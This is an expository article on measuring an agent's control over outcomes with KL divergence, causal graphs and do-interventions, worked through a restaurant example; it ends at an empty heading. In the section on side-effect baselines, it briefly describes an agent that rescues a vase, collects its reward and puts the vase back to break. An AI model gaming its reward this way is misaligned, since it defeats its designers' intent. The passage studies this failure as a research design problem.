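# Measuring an agent's control over outcomes with information theory

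## The probability, information and causal ideas needed

An agent has control over an outcome when what it wants affects what happens. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software, and the want may be replaced by another internal variable, such as a goal stored in a program's memory. Information-theoretic measures of control express the size of this effect in bits, the unit of information, and draw on both information theory and causal modelling. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, describes how much someone can learn about one uncertain variable by observing another. Causal modelling, which owes much of its present form to Judea Pearl, describes what happens when someone changes a variable instead of just observing it.

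To measure an agent's control over outcomes, we need to know how much the agent's wishes change what happens, and we need a unit for the answer. Suppose a diner wants soup and soup arrives. The wish may have had a lot to do with it, or nothing (perhaps the kitchen had only soup left). We can't tell from one meal, so we need to compare the probability of soup when the diner wants it with the probability when the diner doesn't.

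The simplest comparison is the average causal effect, which is the probability of a result with the cause switched on minus its probability with the cause switched off. For numerical results, it is the difference between the averages. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) object in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that this misses part of the influence, because a cause can change how widely a result varies without changing its average. Some outcomes, such as which of twenty dishes someone picks from a menu, have no numbers to average. Measures in bits compare whole lists of probabilities, so they apply to any set of outcomes, including those with no natural order.

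### Entropy and divergence

A random variable is a feature of the world that can take several values, each with some probability. $P(x)$ is the probability that $X$ takes the value $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $Y$ takes the value $y$ given that $X$ has the value $x$. A variable's distribution gives the probability of each of its values.

How uncertain is someone who knows the distribution but has not yet seen the value? Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), asked for a measure with three properties. It should change continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely options, it should grow with their number. And when a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the uncertainty at each stage. Only one formula satisfies all three, apart from the choice of unit:

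$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

This is the entropy of $X$. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. The logarithm lets amounts of information be added, so two punched cards can hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible hole patterns is squared.

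Shannon put little weight on the uniqueness theorem and thought the real justification for his definition of entropy lay in its implications. One is that entropy limits how compactly messages can be encoded. Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, a long message takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, and no code can use fewer.

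Now suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the four letters are equally likely, and so gives each of them a code of two digits. Every letter costs 2 digits, and the mistake wastes 0.25 of a digit per letter. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence generalises this waste. For a distribution $P$ and a second distribution $Q$ to compare it with,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

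With the source's true probabilities as $P$ and the equal ones as $Q$, the formula gives 0.25 bits. The web reference *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* also interprets this quantity as the expected extra message length per item from coding with the wrong distribution. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced it for a different purpose, the statistical problem of discriminating between populations.

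Three properties of the divergence matter for measuring control. First, it is never negative, even though single terms of the sum can be negative where $P$ makes a value less likely than $Q$ does, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives a short proof. Second, the choice of baseline matters because swapping the two distributions can change the divergence. The divergence of a coin that lands heads three times in four from a fair coin is about 0.189 bits, but that of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.208 bits. Third, the divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives probability zero to a value that $P$ allows.

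### Mutual information and channels

Entropy concerns one variable. For two, let $H(X \mid Y)$ be the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after someone learns $Y$. The mutual information between them is the amount by which that learning reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability that the two values occur together. The right-hand form is a KL divergence that compares how $X$ and $Y$ actually occur together with how they would if they were independent. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, therefore describe it as a deviation from independence.

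Shannon's own example shows why the definition takes this form. A telegraph sends 1,000 symbols a second, each a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and noise flips one symbol in a hundred. The receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong, and this uncertainty amounts to 0.081 bits per symbol. The mutual information between input and output is therefore 0.919 bits per symbol, or 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 given by counting correct symbols. If the noise makes the output independent of the input, half of the symbols still arrive correct by chance, but the mutual information is zero. Similarly, a fair number of a person's wishes will come true even if those wishes have no effect on anything.

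The telegraph line is a channel, and in information theory a channel is nothing more than a table of probabilities $P(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. Shannon's has two rows: a 0 arrives as 0 with probability 0.99 and as 1 with probability 0.01, and the reverse for a 1. No wire is necessary. A light switch and a lamp make a channel, and so do a customer's order and the dish that comes out of the kitchen. The table leaves open how often each input occurs, so a channel has no mutual information of its own until somebody specifies the input probabilities. (Its capacity is the largest value that any choice of them can produce, and "empowerment" is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations or states.)

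Channels can also run in series, with the output of one as the input of the next. Each entry in the table for the whole chain is a sum over the possible middle values. Each term in the sum is the probability of reaching a middle value from the first input, multiplied by the probability of going from that value to the final output. Pearl calls this kind of sum the law of total probability.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

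Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$. Knowing the dish on the table reduces uncertainty about the diner's preference as much as knowing the preference reduces uncertainty about the dish. A measure of control can't be symmetric, because influence has a direction. Even a complete record of how often each preference goes with each dish doesn't establish that direction. The record is equally consistent with preferences leading to dishes and with people coming to like whatever the kitchen gives them. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl, 2009) stresses that even a fully specified joint distribution does not determine what would happen under an outside intervention. Determining that also requires causal assumptions.

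A causal graph is a way to write those assumptions down. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. The variables with arrows into $X$ are the parents of $X$. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable ends up as its own cause. Most questions about an agent's control over outcomes fit one graph with four variables:

**surroundings (S) → preference (V) → action (A) → outcome (O)**

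An agent's surroundings affect its preference, its preference affects its action, and its action affects the outcome. There may also be two other causal paths. First, the surroundings can affect the outcome directly. For example, cold weather makes people want soup and also leads the kitchen to cook more of it, so the weather is a confounder, a common cause of preference and outcome. Second, the preference can affect the outcome without going through the action, as when a waiter who knows a regular customer's tastes corrects the order without being asked.

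The graph also gives a recipe for the probabilities. Each variable depends directly only on its parents, so the probability of a whole course of events is a product with one factor per variable. With both side paths present,

$$P(s,v,a,o) = P(s)\;P(v \mid s)\;P(a \mid v)\;P(o \mid a,v,s)$$

Each factor describes one mechanism: how surroundings arise, how they form preferences, how preferences turn into actions, and how everything together produces the outcome.

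To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside and so cut it off from its usual causes. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes this as $do(x)$ and defines it as a change to the model: delete the function that normally determines $X$, put the constant $x$ in its place, and leave the rest alone. On the graph, the arrows into $X$ disappear and the arrows out of it stay. In the product, the factor for $X$ drops out. For an intervention on the preference, what remains is

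$$P(s,a,o \mid do(v)) = P(s)\;P(a \mid v)\;P(o \mid a,v,s)$$

and the probability of an outcome follows by adding over all surroundings and actions:

$$P(o \mid do(v)) = \sum_{s,a} P(s)\;P(a \mid v)\;P(o \mid a,v,s)$$

By contrast, $P(o \mid v)$ is the probability of the outcome given that someone merely observes the preference. Pearl illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs according to the season. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but turning it on by hand reveals nothing about the season.

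The probability of an outcome given an action can differ widely from its probability when an intervention sets the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes Cheryl, who on one day in five has a potassium deficiency that she can't detect. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines, but the probability of a migraine given that she has eaten a banana is about 0.65, because eating one is a sign of the deficiency. Under $do(\text{banana})$ the probability is 0.26, which is her overall rate of migraines.

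Outside a model, the nearest thing to a do-operator is a randomised trial. When a coin flip decides who takes a drug, education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it, so the trial removes in reality the influences that a do-operator removes from the model by deleting arrows. The calculation still assumes what Pearl calls autonomy, which means that one mechanism can be altered while the others go on working as before. This is plausible for sprinklers but less obvious for preferences, since changing a preference may also require changing related beliefs and habits.

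Under this assumption, $P(o \mid do(v))$ is defined even for preferences that nobody in the data had. Ay and Polani point out that ordinary conditional probabilities are defined only for values that occur with positive probability.

### A diner, an order and a kitchen

A small example has all of these parts. A diner prefers soup or salad with equal probability. The diner orders the preferred dish 90% of the time and the other dish 10% of the time, perhaps after misreading the menu. The kitchen delivers the dish ordered 80% of the time and the other dish otherwise. The preference affects the delivery only through the order, and nothing that influences the diner, such as the weather, also influences the kitchen.

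The example consists of two channels in series:

| Stage | Input | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference to order | prefers soup | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Preference to order | prefers salad | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Order to dish | orders soup | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Order to dish | orders salad | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Now set the preference to soup from outside. The factor that made soup and salad equally likely preferences drops out, so it plays no part in the answer; the result would be the same in a town where 99% of people preferred salad. With no side paths the surroundings drop out too, and only the sum over the two possible orders remains:

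$$P(\text{soup} \mid do(\text{prefers soup})) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

An observer who watched this restaurant without intervening would arrive at the same figure. Janzing and colleagues note that $P(y \mid do(x))$ and $P(y \mid x)$ agree when the dependence between two variables comes entirely from the first influencing the second, with no common cause, and the diner meets that condition.

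Evenings when the diner orders soup as planned and the kitchen sends it out account for 0.72 of the 0.74. The other 0.02 comes from evenings when the diner orders salad by mistake and the kitchen mistakenly sends out soup. Those evenings count too, because 0.74 is the probability that soup reaches the table, however it gets there.

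## How far one preference shifts the probability of an outcome

A diner who prefers soup gets it with probability 0.74, but that figure means little until we know how often soup reaches other people's tables. One natural comparison is the population average. Pick a preference at random, in the proportions in which people hold them, set the diner's preference to it and see what arrives. The resulting baseline is

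$$\bar P(o) = \sum_{v'} p(v')\,P(o \mid do(v'))$$

where $p(v')$ is the share of people with preference $v'$. (Other baselines are possible, and the choice can change the answer a good deal.) In the restaurant, half of the diners prefer salad and get soup with probability 0.26, so the baseline for soup is 0.5.

The log-ratio score compares the two probabilities for one preference and one outcome:

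$$s(v,o) = \log_2 \frac{P(o \mid do(v))}{\bar P(o)}$$

A score of 1 bit means the preference doubles the probability of the outcome, and a score of −1 bit means the preference halves it. For the diner who prefers soup, soup scores $\log_2(0.74/0.5) = 0.566$ bits and salad scores $\log_2(0.26/0.5) = -0.943$ bits.

To get one number for the preference as a whole, average these scores over the outcomes that follow from it. This is the KL score, and it equals the KL divergence of the outcome distribution under $do(v)$ from the baseline:

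$$K(v) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(v))\; s(v,o) = D\big(P(O \mid do(v)) \,\|\, \bar P(O)\big)$$

Here it is $0.74 \times 0.566 - 0.26 \times 0.943 = 0.173$ bits. A clerk who records what soup-lovers order using a code designed for all customers therefore uses an average of 0.173 more bits per meal than necessary.

Researchers have arrived at the log-ratio score in several ways. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) call it "effect information" and point out that it is the logarithm of a ratio based on the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who held that a cause makes its effect more likely than it is overall.

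### Why rare preferences score higher

Suppose now that 90% of diners prefer soup, while the menu, the diners' rate of misreading it and the kitchen stay exactly as they were. The baseline for soup rises to $0.9 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.26 = 0.692$, and the scores change with it:

| Preference | Share of diners | Log-ratio score, soup | Log-ratio score, salad | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup | 90% | 0.097 | −0.244 | 0.008 |
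| Prefers salad | 10% | −1.412 | 1.265 | 0.569 |

Each diner still gets the preferred dish 74% of the time, but the KL score of the salad preference is about seventy times that of the soup preference. This is because soup-lovers now make up most of the baseline, so a soup-lover is compared mostly with other soup-lovers. *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2017) gives an identity that quantifies this effect. The probability of an outcome given a cause, minus its average probability, equals the difference between its probabilities with and without the cause, multiplied by the share of cases that lack the cause. In the restaurant, the difference between the probabilities with and without the preference is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. A soup-lover's chance of soup therefore exceeds the baseline by only 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048, while a salad-lover's chance of salad exceeds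 it by 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the score. The baseline is a sum of terms that can't be negative, and one of them belongs to the preference $v$ itself. Dropping all the others gives

$$\bar P(o) \;\ge\; p(v)\,P(o \mid do(v))$$

Dividing shows that the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $1/p(v)$ for every outcome that $v$ can produce. So no log-ratio score exceeds $\log_2(1/p(v))$, and neither does their average:

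$$K(v) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p(v)}$$

A preference reaches the ceiling only if no other preference ever leads to any of the same outcomes. If preferences are split evenly between soup and salad, the ceiling is 1 bit for each. With a 90–10 split, it is 0.152 bits for the soup preference and 3.32 bits for the salad preference, so the soup preference would score low even if the kitchen never made a mistake.

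As salad-lovers become rarer, the soup preference's score falls toward zero and the salad preference's score approaches 0.724 bits, the divergence between the two groups' outcomes. Schamberg and Coleman (2018) derive this pattern in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* for a signal that is usually off and occasionally on. The signal's average influence over time tends to zero, although each rare "on" makes a large difference to what follows.

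Sprenger considers dependence on the base rate a serious fault. In a drug trial with 100 patients on the treatment and 50 in the control group, the gap between the treated patients' recovery rate and the average can be at most 1/3. If the group sizes are reversed, the gap can be as large as 2/3. The drug's strength should not depend on how the experimenters divided their patients. Comolatti and Hoel similarly object that a light switch's power over the bulb would vary with the habits of the person who flips it.

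These objections are decisive if the score is meant to describe only the mechanism, whether drug, switch or kitchen. They matter less if the question is how far a person's own preference, as opposed to a typical one, changes what that person gets. A soup-lover in a town of soup-lovers would do almost as well with a random neighbour's preference. The score of 0.008 bits correctly reflects this, but it doesn't imply that the kitchen ignores orders.

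### Sign, zero probabilities and separate outcomes

A log-ratio score is positive when the preference makes the outcome more likely than it is under the baseline, and negative when the preference makes the outcome less likely. The KL score, like any KL divergence, is never negative.

The KL score therefore doesn't depend on whether a shift is welcome. Suppose that 80% of the time, the kitchen delivers the dish the diner didn't order. With preferences evenly split, a soup-lover now gets soup with probability 0.26 and salad with probability 0.74. The KL score is still 0.173 bits, because the shift away from the baseline is as large as before. Only the log-ratio scores show that the direction has changed, with the score for soup falling from 0.566 to −0.943. A high KL score is evidence that the preference affects the outcome, but not that the person benefits.

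If a preference makes an outcome impossible, that outcome's log-ratio score is minus infinity, but it adds nothing to the KL score because it has no weight in the average. If the baseline gives zero probability to an outcome that the preference makes possible, both scores are infinite. When the baseline is the population average, the ceiling rules this out for any preference that somebody holds, but not for one that nobody holds. For example, if no one has ever wanted or received the fish, the first diner who wants it and might get it has an infinite score. When the baseline is small, even a slight change to it can shift the log-ratio score considerably. Revising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 3.3 bits.

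Log-ratio scores add when two outcomes are independent both under the intervention and in the baseline, because logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose diners also prefer either window tables or wall tables, independently of their taste in food, and the waiter who assigns tables has no contact with the kitchen. The score for soup at a window table is then the score for soup plus the score for the window table, and the KL scores add too. An outcome unrelated to the diner, such as a coin toss in the next room, contributes zero.

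The KL scores of two outcomes may not add even if the outcomes are independent under the intervention. Suppose the diner eats at the same restaurant twice, with the same preference and an independent chance of error each time. The two meals are independent once we fix the preference, but they are correlated in the baseline, because a diner who gets soup at lunch is more likely to be a soup-lover, who will probably get soup again at dinner. With an even split, the KL score for the two meals together is about 0.31 bits, which is less than twice 0.173. Simple addition would have to fail eventually, because six meals at 0.173 bits each would exceed the 1-bit ceiling.

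### Differences, ratios and Good's causal tendency

The average causal effect, the difference $P(o \mid do(v)) - P(o \mid do(v'))$, is easier to explain than a logarithmic measure. For soup it is 0.48, whatever share of the population prefers soup. Sprenger argues that it should be the default measure of causal strength, and two of his arguments apply directly to the diner.

If a cause acts on an effect only through an intermediate step, Sprenger thinks the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its links. He proves that among measures that compare a cause's presence with its absence, only the difference in the effect's probability (or a rescaling that preserves its rankings) has this property. In the restaurant example, preferring soup instead of salad raises the probability of ordering soup by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and ordering soup raises the probability of getting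 it by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The product is 0.48, which is also the difference for the whole chain. KL scores don't combine this way. With even splits, they are 0.531 bits for the first link and 0.278 for the second, whose product is 0.148, while the whole chain scores 0.173.

The other argument concerns irrelevant effects. Rain in New York raises umbrella sales but does not affect whether FC Barcelona wins its next Champions League match. A ratio of probabilities gives the rain as much influence over "more umbrellas sold and Barcelona wins" as over umbrella sales alone, because Barcelona's chance of winning cancels out. Sprenger regards this as absurd and gives a medical example. By the ratio, a painkiller that does nothing for cholesterol is as effective at "relieving headache and lowering cholesterol" as at relieving headache alone, so a doctor might prescribe it for the wrong purpose.

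The painkiller example shows why we shouldn't read a log-ratio score for a combined outcome as if it applied to each part. If this counts against measuring total influence in bits, though, a similar problem counts against using differences in probability. If we add a fair coin toss to the description of the diner's evening, the difference for "soup and heads" is 0.24, half the difference for soup alone, although the diner's influence over the evening is the same. Differences add over mutually exclusive outcomes, so the effect of extra homework on passing an exam is its effect on passing with honours plus its effect on an ordinary pass. Log ratios add over independent outcomes that occur together, which is more useful when an agent affects many separate things.

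I. J. Good, a statistician and philosopher of science, proposed a different log ratio in 1961 in a pair of articles called "A Causal Calculus". He measured the tendency of one event to cause another by the evidence that the *absence* of the effect would provide against the cause. If a captain orders a firing squad to shoot, the prisoner almost certainly dies, so a prisoner who is still standing is strong evidence that the captain gave no order. In the notation used here, with $v'$ as the alternative preference,

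$$Q(v,o) = \log_2 \frac{1 - P(o \mid do(v'))}{1 - P(o \mid do(v))}$$

The log-ratio score concerns how much likelier the outcome becomes, and Good's measure concerns how much rarer failure becomes.

In *Actual Causation*, De Craecker applies Good's measure to a game in which shaking an urn weakens the effect of a player's choice. The player chooses whether to put a red ball on the left or right side of the urn, and a black ball goes on the other side. Someone then shakes the urn four times, and each shake swaps the balls with probability 1/4. The player wins if the red ball ends up on the left. A player who starts it on the left wins if the number of swaps is even, which has probability 17/32, and a player who starts it on the right wins with probability 15/32. Good's measure is then $\log_2(17/15)$, or 0.18 bits. More shakes reduce it further, and a single shake that swaps the balls with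 probability 1/2 reduces it to zero.

De Craecker contrasts this with Pearl's "probability of sufficiency", the probability that the choice would have brought about a win in games where the player chose otherwise and lost. That probability is 1, because a player who starts the red ball on the right and loses must have had an even number of swaps, and the opposite choice would have won with the same swaps. The choice was therefore certain to matter in hindsight, even though it barely shifted the odds in advance. An agent who can't foresee the shakes can use only that small shift, so Good's figure is more informative for measuring control.

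*Probabilistic measures of causal strength* (Fitelson and Hitchcock, 2011) compares the main proposals for binary causes and effects, including Good's measure, the difference, the ratio and a measure of "causal power" from the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Cheng's measure divides the difference by the probability that the effect doesn't occur without the cause. Fitelson and Hitchcock found that it always ranks cases in the same order as Good's, but that most of the other measures disagree with one another, sometimes drastically. Three wishes, each held by half of the diners, illustrate the disagreement. Wanting an off-menu dish raises the chance of getting it from 1% to 10%. For bread, the chance rises from 90% to 99%, and for a window table, from 40% to 60%.

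| Wish | Difference | Log ratio, with and without the wish | Good's measure | Log-ratio score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-menu dish | 0.09 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.023 |
| Bread | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.32 | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| Window table | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.029 |

All columns except the difference are in bits. The window table ranks first by the difference, the off-menu dish by either log ratio, and bread by Good's measure and the KL score. Bread ranks first by the KL score because the score also includes the evenings without bread. Wanting bread cuts the frequency of those evenings from an average of 5.5% to 1%, a more than fivefold change, whereas wanting the off-menu dish less than doubles the average chance of getting it.

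Comolatti and Hoel see much more agreement among measures of causation. They argue that popular measures combine sufficiency (how probable the effect is given the cause) and necessity (how improbable it is without the cause). In a simulated system with eight states, most of the dozen or so measures they tried rose as the system became less random and fell as more causes led to the same effects. This is compatible with the table. Wanting the off-menu dish is almost necessary for getting it but rarely sufficient, while wanting bread is almost sufficient but hardly necessary. Because the measures weigh sufficiency and necessity differently, they will agree when both increase, as in the simulation, but may disagree when one increases at the other's expense.

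No single number preserves everything in the underlying probabilities. In *Probabilistic Causality*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon objects to Good's approach on the grounds that replacing probabilities with measures of relevance sacrifices crucial information. For instance, a log-ratio score of 1 bit could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%, so it makes sense to report the probabilities next to the score.

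All the comparative measures can also give an action a score near zero even though it caused the outcome, which may or may not be a flaw. In an example that Sprenger discusses, an assassin poisons the king's wine while a reliable second assassin waits to shoot him if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks the wine and the poison kills him. The poisoning made almost no difference to the probability of his death, so the difference and the log-ratio score are both close to zero. An agent can likewise bring about exactly what it wants by its own action and score zero, because the same thing would have happened anyway.

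### Scores for a single history

Schamberg and Coleman distinguish three kinds of causal question about sequences of events. For example, we can ask whether dieting affects weight in general, whether eating salad caused one person's weight loss, or which diets most affect the range of possible results. An average over all causes and effects answers the first question. A log ratio for a particular cause and a particular effect could answer the second, but Schamberg and Coleman consider its negative values hard to interpret, and a full answer would require knowing what would have happened to the same person on another diet. They therefore concentrate on the third kind of question, and use a KL divergence to measure how a particular cause affects the whole distribution of effects.

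The restaurant example shows why they are cautious about single cases. Occasionally, a customer who prefers soup orders salad by mistake, and the kitchen mistakenly sends soup. The soup still scores 0.566 bits, the same as when nothing goes wrong. The score measures how much the preference changes the probability of soup, not how a particular bowl came to be served.

Their measure applies the KL score step by step to sequences that unfold over time. Let $Y$ be the sequence whose influence we want to measure, $X$ the one that it may influence, and $Z$ any other relevant record. At step $i$ the measure is

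$$C_i = D\big(P(X_i \mid \text{past of } X, Y, Z)\,\|\,P(X_i \mid \text{past of } X, Z)\big)$$

This version uses observed probabilities, so it measures how much the past of $Y$ improves predictions of $X$. Schamberg and Coleman also define an interventional version, in which $do(\cdot)$ sets the past of $Y$ in the first distribution. They find that the two versions agree in their worked examples, but they don't expect the versions to agree for stock prices.

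The reduction in uncertainty has the same average as the KL score, but it can mislead in individual cases. When 90% of diners prefer soup, learning either preference reduces the entropy of the dish by 0.064 bits, although the KL score is 0.008 for the common preference and 0.569 for the rare one. The reduction can even be negative. Schamberg and Coleman consider a result that is almost certain except after one rare event, which makes it a coin toss. The event has a large effect on the result, but it increases uncertainty.

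In another of their examples, two binary sequences keep copying each other's last value, each with a small probability of error. Since $X$ copies $Y$, which has just copied $X$, each value of $X$ can nearly always be predicted from its value two steps earlier. With an error rate of 1%, a step where $Y$ copied correctly scores about 0.004 bits. A step where $Y$ made an error scores about 5.5 bits, because the error makes a confident prediction wrong. As the error rate goes to zero, the score for an error grows without limit. A very high score may therefore reflect a more confident baseline prediction, even though the mechanism is no stronger.

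Schamberg and Coleman interpret the score through gambling. For a gambler who bets optimally on a race, it equals the expected gain in the logarithm of wealth from knowing the past of $Y$ before that race. In the restaurant example, suppose someone takes bets on which dish will arrive, at odds that cost even the best uninformed bettor 0.1 bits per bet, shrinking wealth by about 7% each time. If 90% of diners are soup-lovers, knowing the diner's preference is worth 0.064 bits on average, which is less than the 0.1 bits lost, so it suggests not betting. But a bettor who can decide case by case should skip the soup-lovers, for whom this knowledge is worth 0.008 bits, and bet on the salad-lovers, for whom it is worth 0.569 bits.

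### When later choices are still open

All of these scores take the rest of the causal graph as given. An agent that plans ahead can also adjust its later actions, and this can change which variables are worth controlling. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, propose a measure for this situation. They imagine a decision-maker who faces a series of variables, can alter some of them, and wants the last one to take a desired value. The "influence power" of a variable $X$ is

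$$\max_x P^*(\text{success} \mid \text{alter } X \text{ to } x) \;-\; \sum_x P(x)\,P^*(\text{success} \mid \text{observe } X = x)$$

where $P^*$ is the highest probability of success that the decision-maker can still reach by choosing well at every later step. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is a difference of probabilities, and unlike the KL score it depends on which outcome the decision-maker wants.

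Tao and colleagues use small examples to show that influence power can be lower or higher than ordinary causal effect. In one example, $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects the result. Switching $X$ on raises the probability of success from 0.18 to 0.82, an average causal effect of 0.64. Yet the influence power of $X$ is zero, because the decision-maker can set $Z$ directly afterwards and succeed with probability 0.9 whatever $X$ was.

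In a contrasting medical example, half of all patients carry a gene that prevents them from recovering if they take a certain drug. Patients without the gene always recover if they take it, and any patient recovers with probability 0.4 without it. A skin test has no therapeutic effect, but it detects the gene in 90% of carriers and gives no false positives. Without the test, a doctor does best to give everyone the drug, and half of them recover. A doctor who tests first can withhold the drug after a positive result, which raises the recovery rate to 0.68. Since 10% of patients would get the test anyway, the recovery rate without any intervention is 0.518. The influence power of the test is the difference between these two rates, 0.162.

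Whether the test affects recovery depends on whether the causal graph includes the doctor's response. If the graph leaves it out, the test has no effect and its log-ratio score for recovery is zero. If the graph includes it, an arrow runs from the test result to the treatment, and the score is $\log_2(0.68/0.518)$, or 0.39 bits. Anyone analyzing an agent's control therefore has to specify which later decisions, by the agent or by others, count as part of the mechanism.

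Influence power can also be negative. In another example, a variable that the decision-maker could alter carries information about a hidden condition. If the decision-maker reads the variable without altering it, the probability of success is 0.65. Altering it destroys the information and lowers the best achievable probability to 0.5. The influence power is −0.15, even though the variable has an average causal effect of 0.08 on the result.

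In simulations, Tao and colleagues compared decision-makers who chose what to alter by influence power with others who used average causal effects. In a task modelled on a doctor's decisions, those using influence power succeeded 65% of the time and those using average causal effects 51%. The rates were 61% and 51% in a task modelled on a trader's decisions, and 75% and 70% in one based on environmental data from Bermuda. The two methods performed about equally well in a farming task, where a single variable mattered most. The advantage of influence power is largest when an action is valuable because of what it makes possible later, since a score that treats later choices as fixed leaves out that value.

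## What the shift is measured against

So far, each score has compared a diner with the average of all diners. Other comparisons are just as easy to calculate and can give very different answers. Take the town where 90% of diners prefer soup, and a soup-lover there who gets soup with probability 0.74. Suppose the kitchen always sends salad to anyone who sits down and orders nothing, and that if this diner had stayed at home, the table would have been empty half the time and otherwise gone to someone else from the town.

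| Baseline | Probability of soup | Log-ratio score, soup | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the town's preferences | 0.692 | 0.097 | 0.008 |
| Null action (the diner orders nothing) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| World without the diner | 0.346 | 1.097 | 1.008 |
| Uniform distribution over the two orders | 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.173 |

The diner, the menu and the kitchen are the same in every row, but the KL score ranges from almost zero to infinity. A score in bits has no meaning without a stated baseline, and the right baseline depends on the question.

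### Typical wishes and doing nothing

Averaging over preferences measures how much it matters that an agent has this preference instead of a typical one. It misleads when nearly everyone wants the same thing. It also requires a list of preferences and a weight for each. These can come from the population of a town, but a single robot belongs to no such population, so the analyst has to make them up. With equal weights on "soup" and "salad", soup scores 0.566 bits for a soup-lover. Splitting "salad" into "Caesar salad" and "Greek salad", with equal weights on all three preferences, lowers the baseline for soup to 0.42 and raises the score to 0.82 bits, assuming the kitchen treats each salad preference as it treated the original one.

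*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) holds that a measure of power should not need an assumed distribution over goals. It criticizes an earlier measure called POWER, which averages the best value an agent could expect to obtain over an assumed distribution of rewards. POWER also fails to separate control from luck, since it is high when the agent gets a lot of reward whatever it does, even though the agent has no control in that situation. The KL score avoids this problem when the baseline is an average over preferences, because the score is zero if no preference makes a difference, but it still needs the assumed distribution.

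A null action is a better baseline if we want to know what changes because the agent acts. But a silent diner in this restaurant never gets soup, so any chance of soup after ordering gives an infinite log ratio. The KL score is infinite even for salad-lovers, because they occasionally get soup by mistake. If the kitchen instead sends soup to one silent diner in 1,000, the KL scores are 6.5 bits for the soup-lover and 1.8 bits for the salad-lover. The salad-lover's 1.8 bits measure a shift away from salad, which the diner would almost certainly have got by staying silent.

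Much thinking about null actions comes from research on side effects, in which designers penalise an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot, but that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Measured against doing nothing, any driver who stays on the road has a lot of influence, and a good driver scores little more than a mediocre one. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, suggest "following the road" as a better default, but add that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task.

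Even where doing nothing is harmless, we have to decide when it begins. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare three options:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline counts the moving hands of a clock as a change. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that an agent penalised this way has a reason to force the world back to its initial state, and so to interfere with other people's actions.
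- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. An agent may then rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.
- The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent no longer gains by putting the vase back.

Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it penalises each effect only once. Lindner and colleagues describe a case where it fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so it has no further reason to close the door.

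The last two options distinguish accumulated influence from present influence. Someone who opened the door an hour ago and has stood still since has had a large effect compared with never having acted, but has no effect compared with doing nothing from now on.

In many environments, a null action can lead to any of several results. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of tests for side effects in a chaotic simulated world, therefore compares the distribution of final states after the agent acts with the distribution after inaction. Comparing two single states would count ordinary randomness as an effect of the agent.

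### Absence and chance

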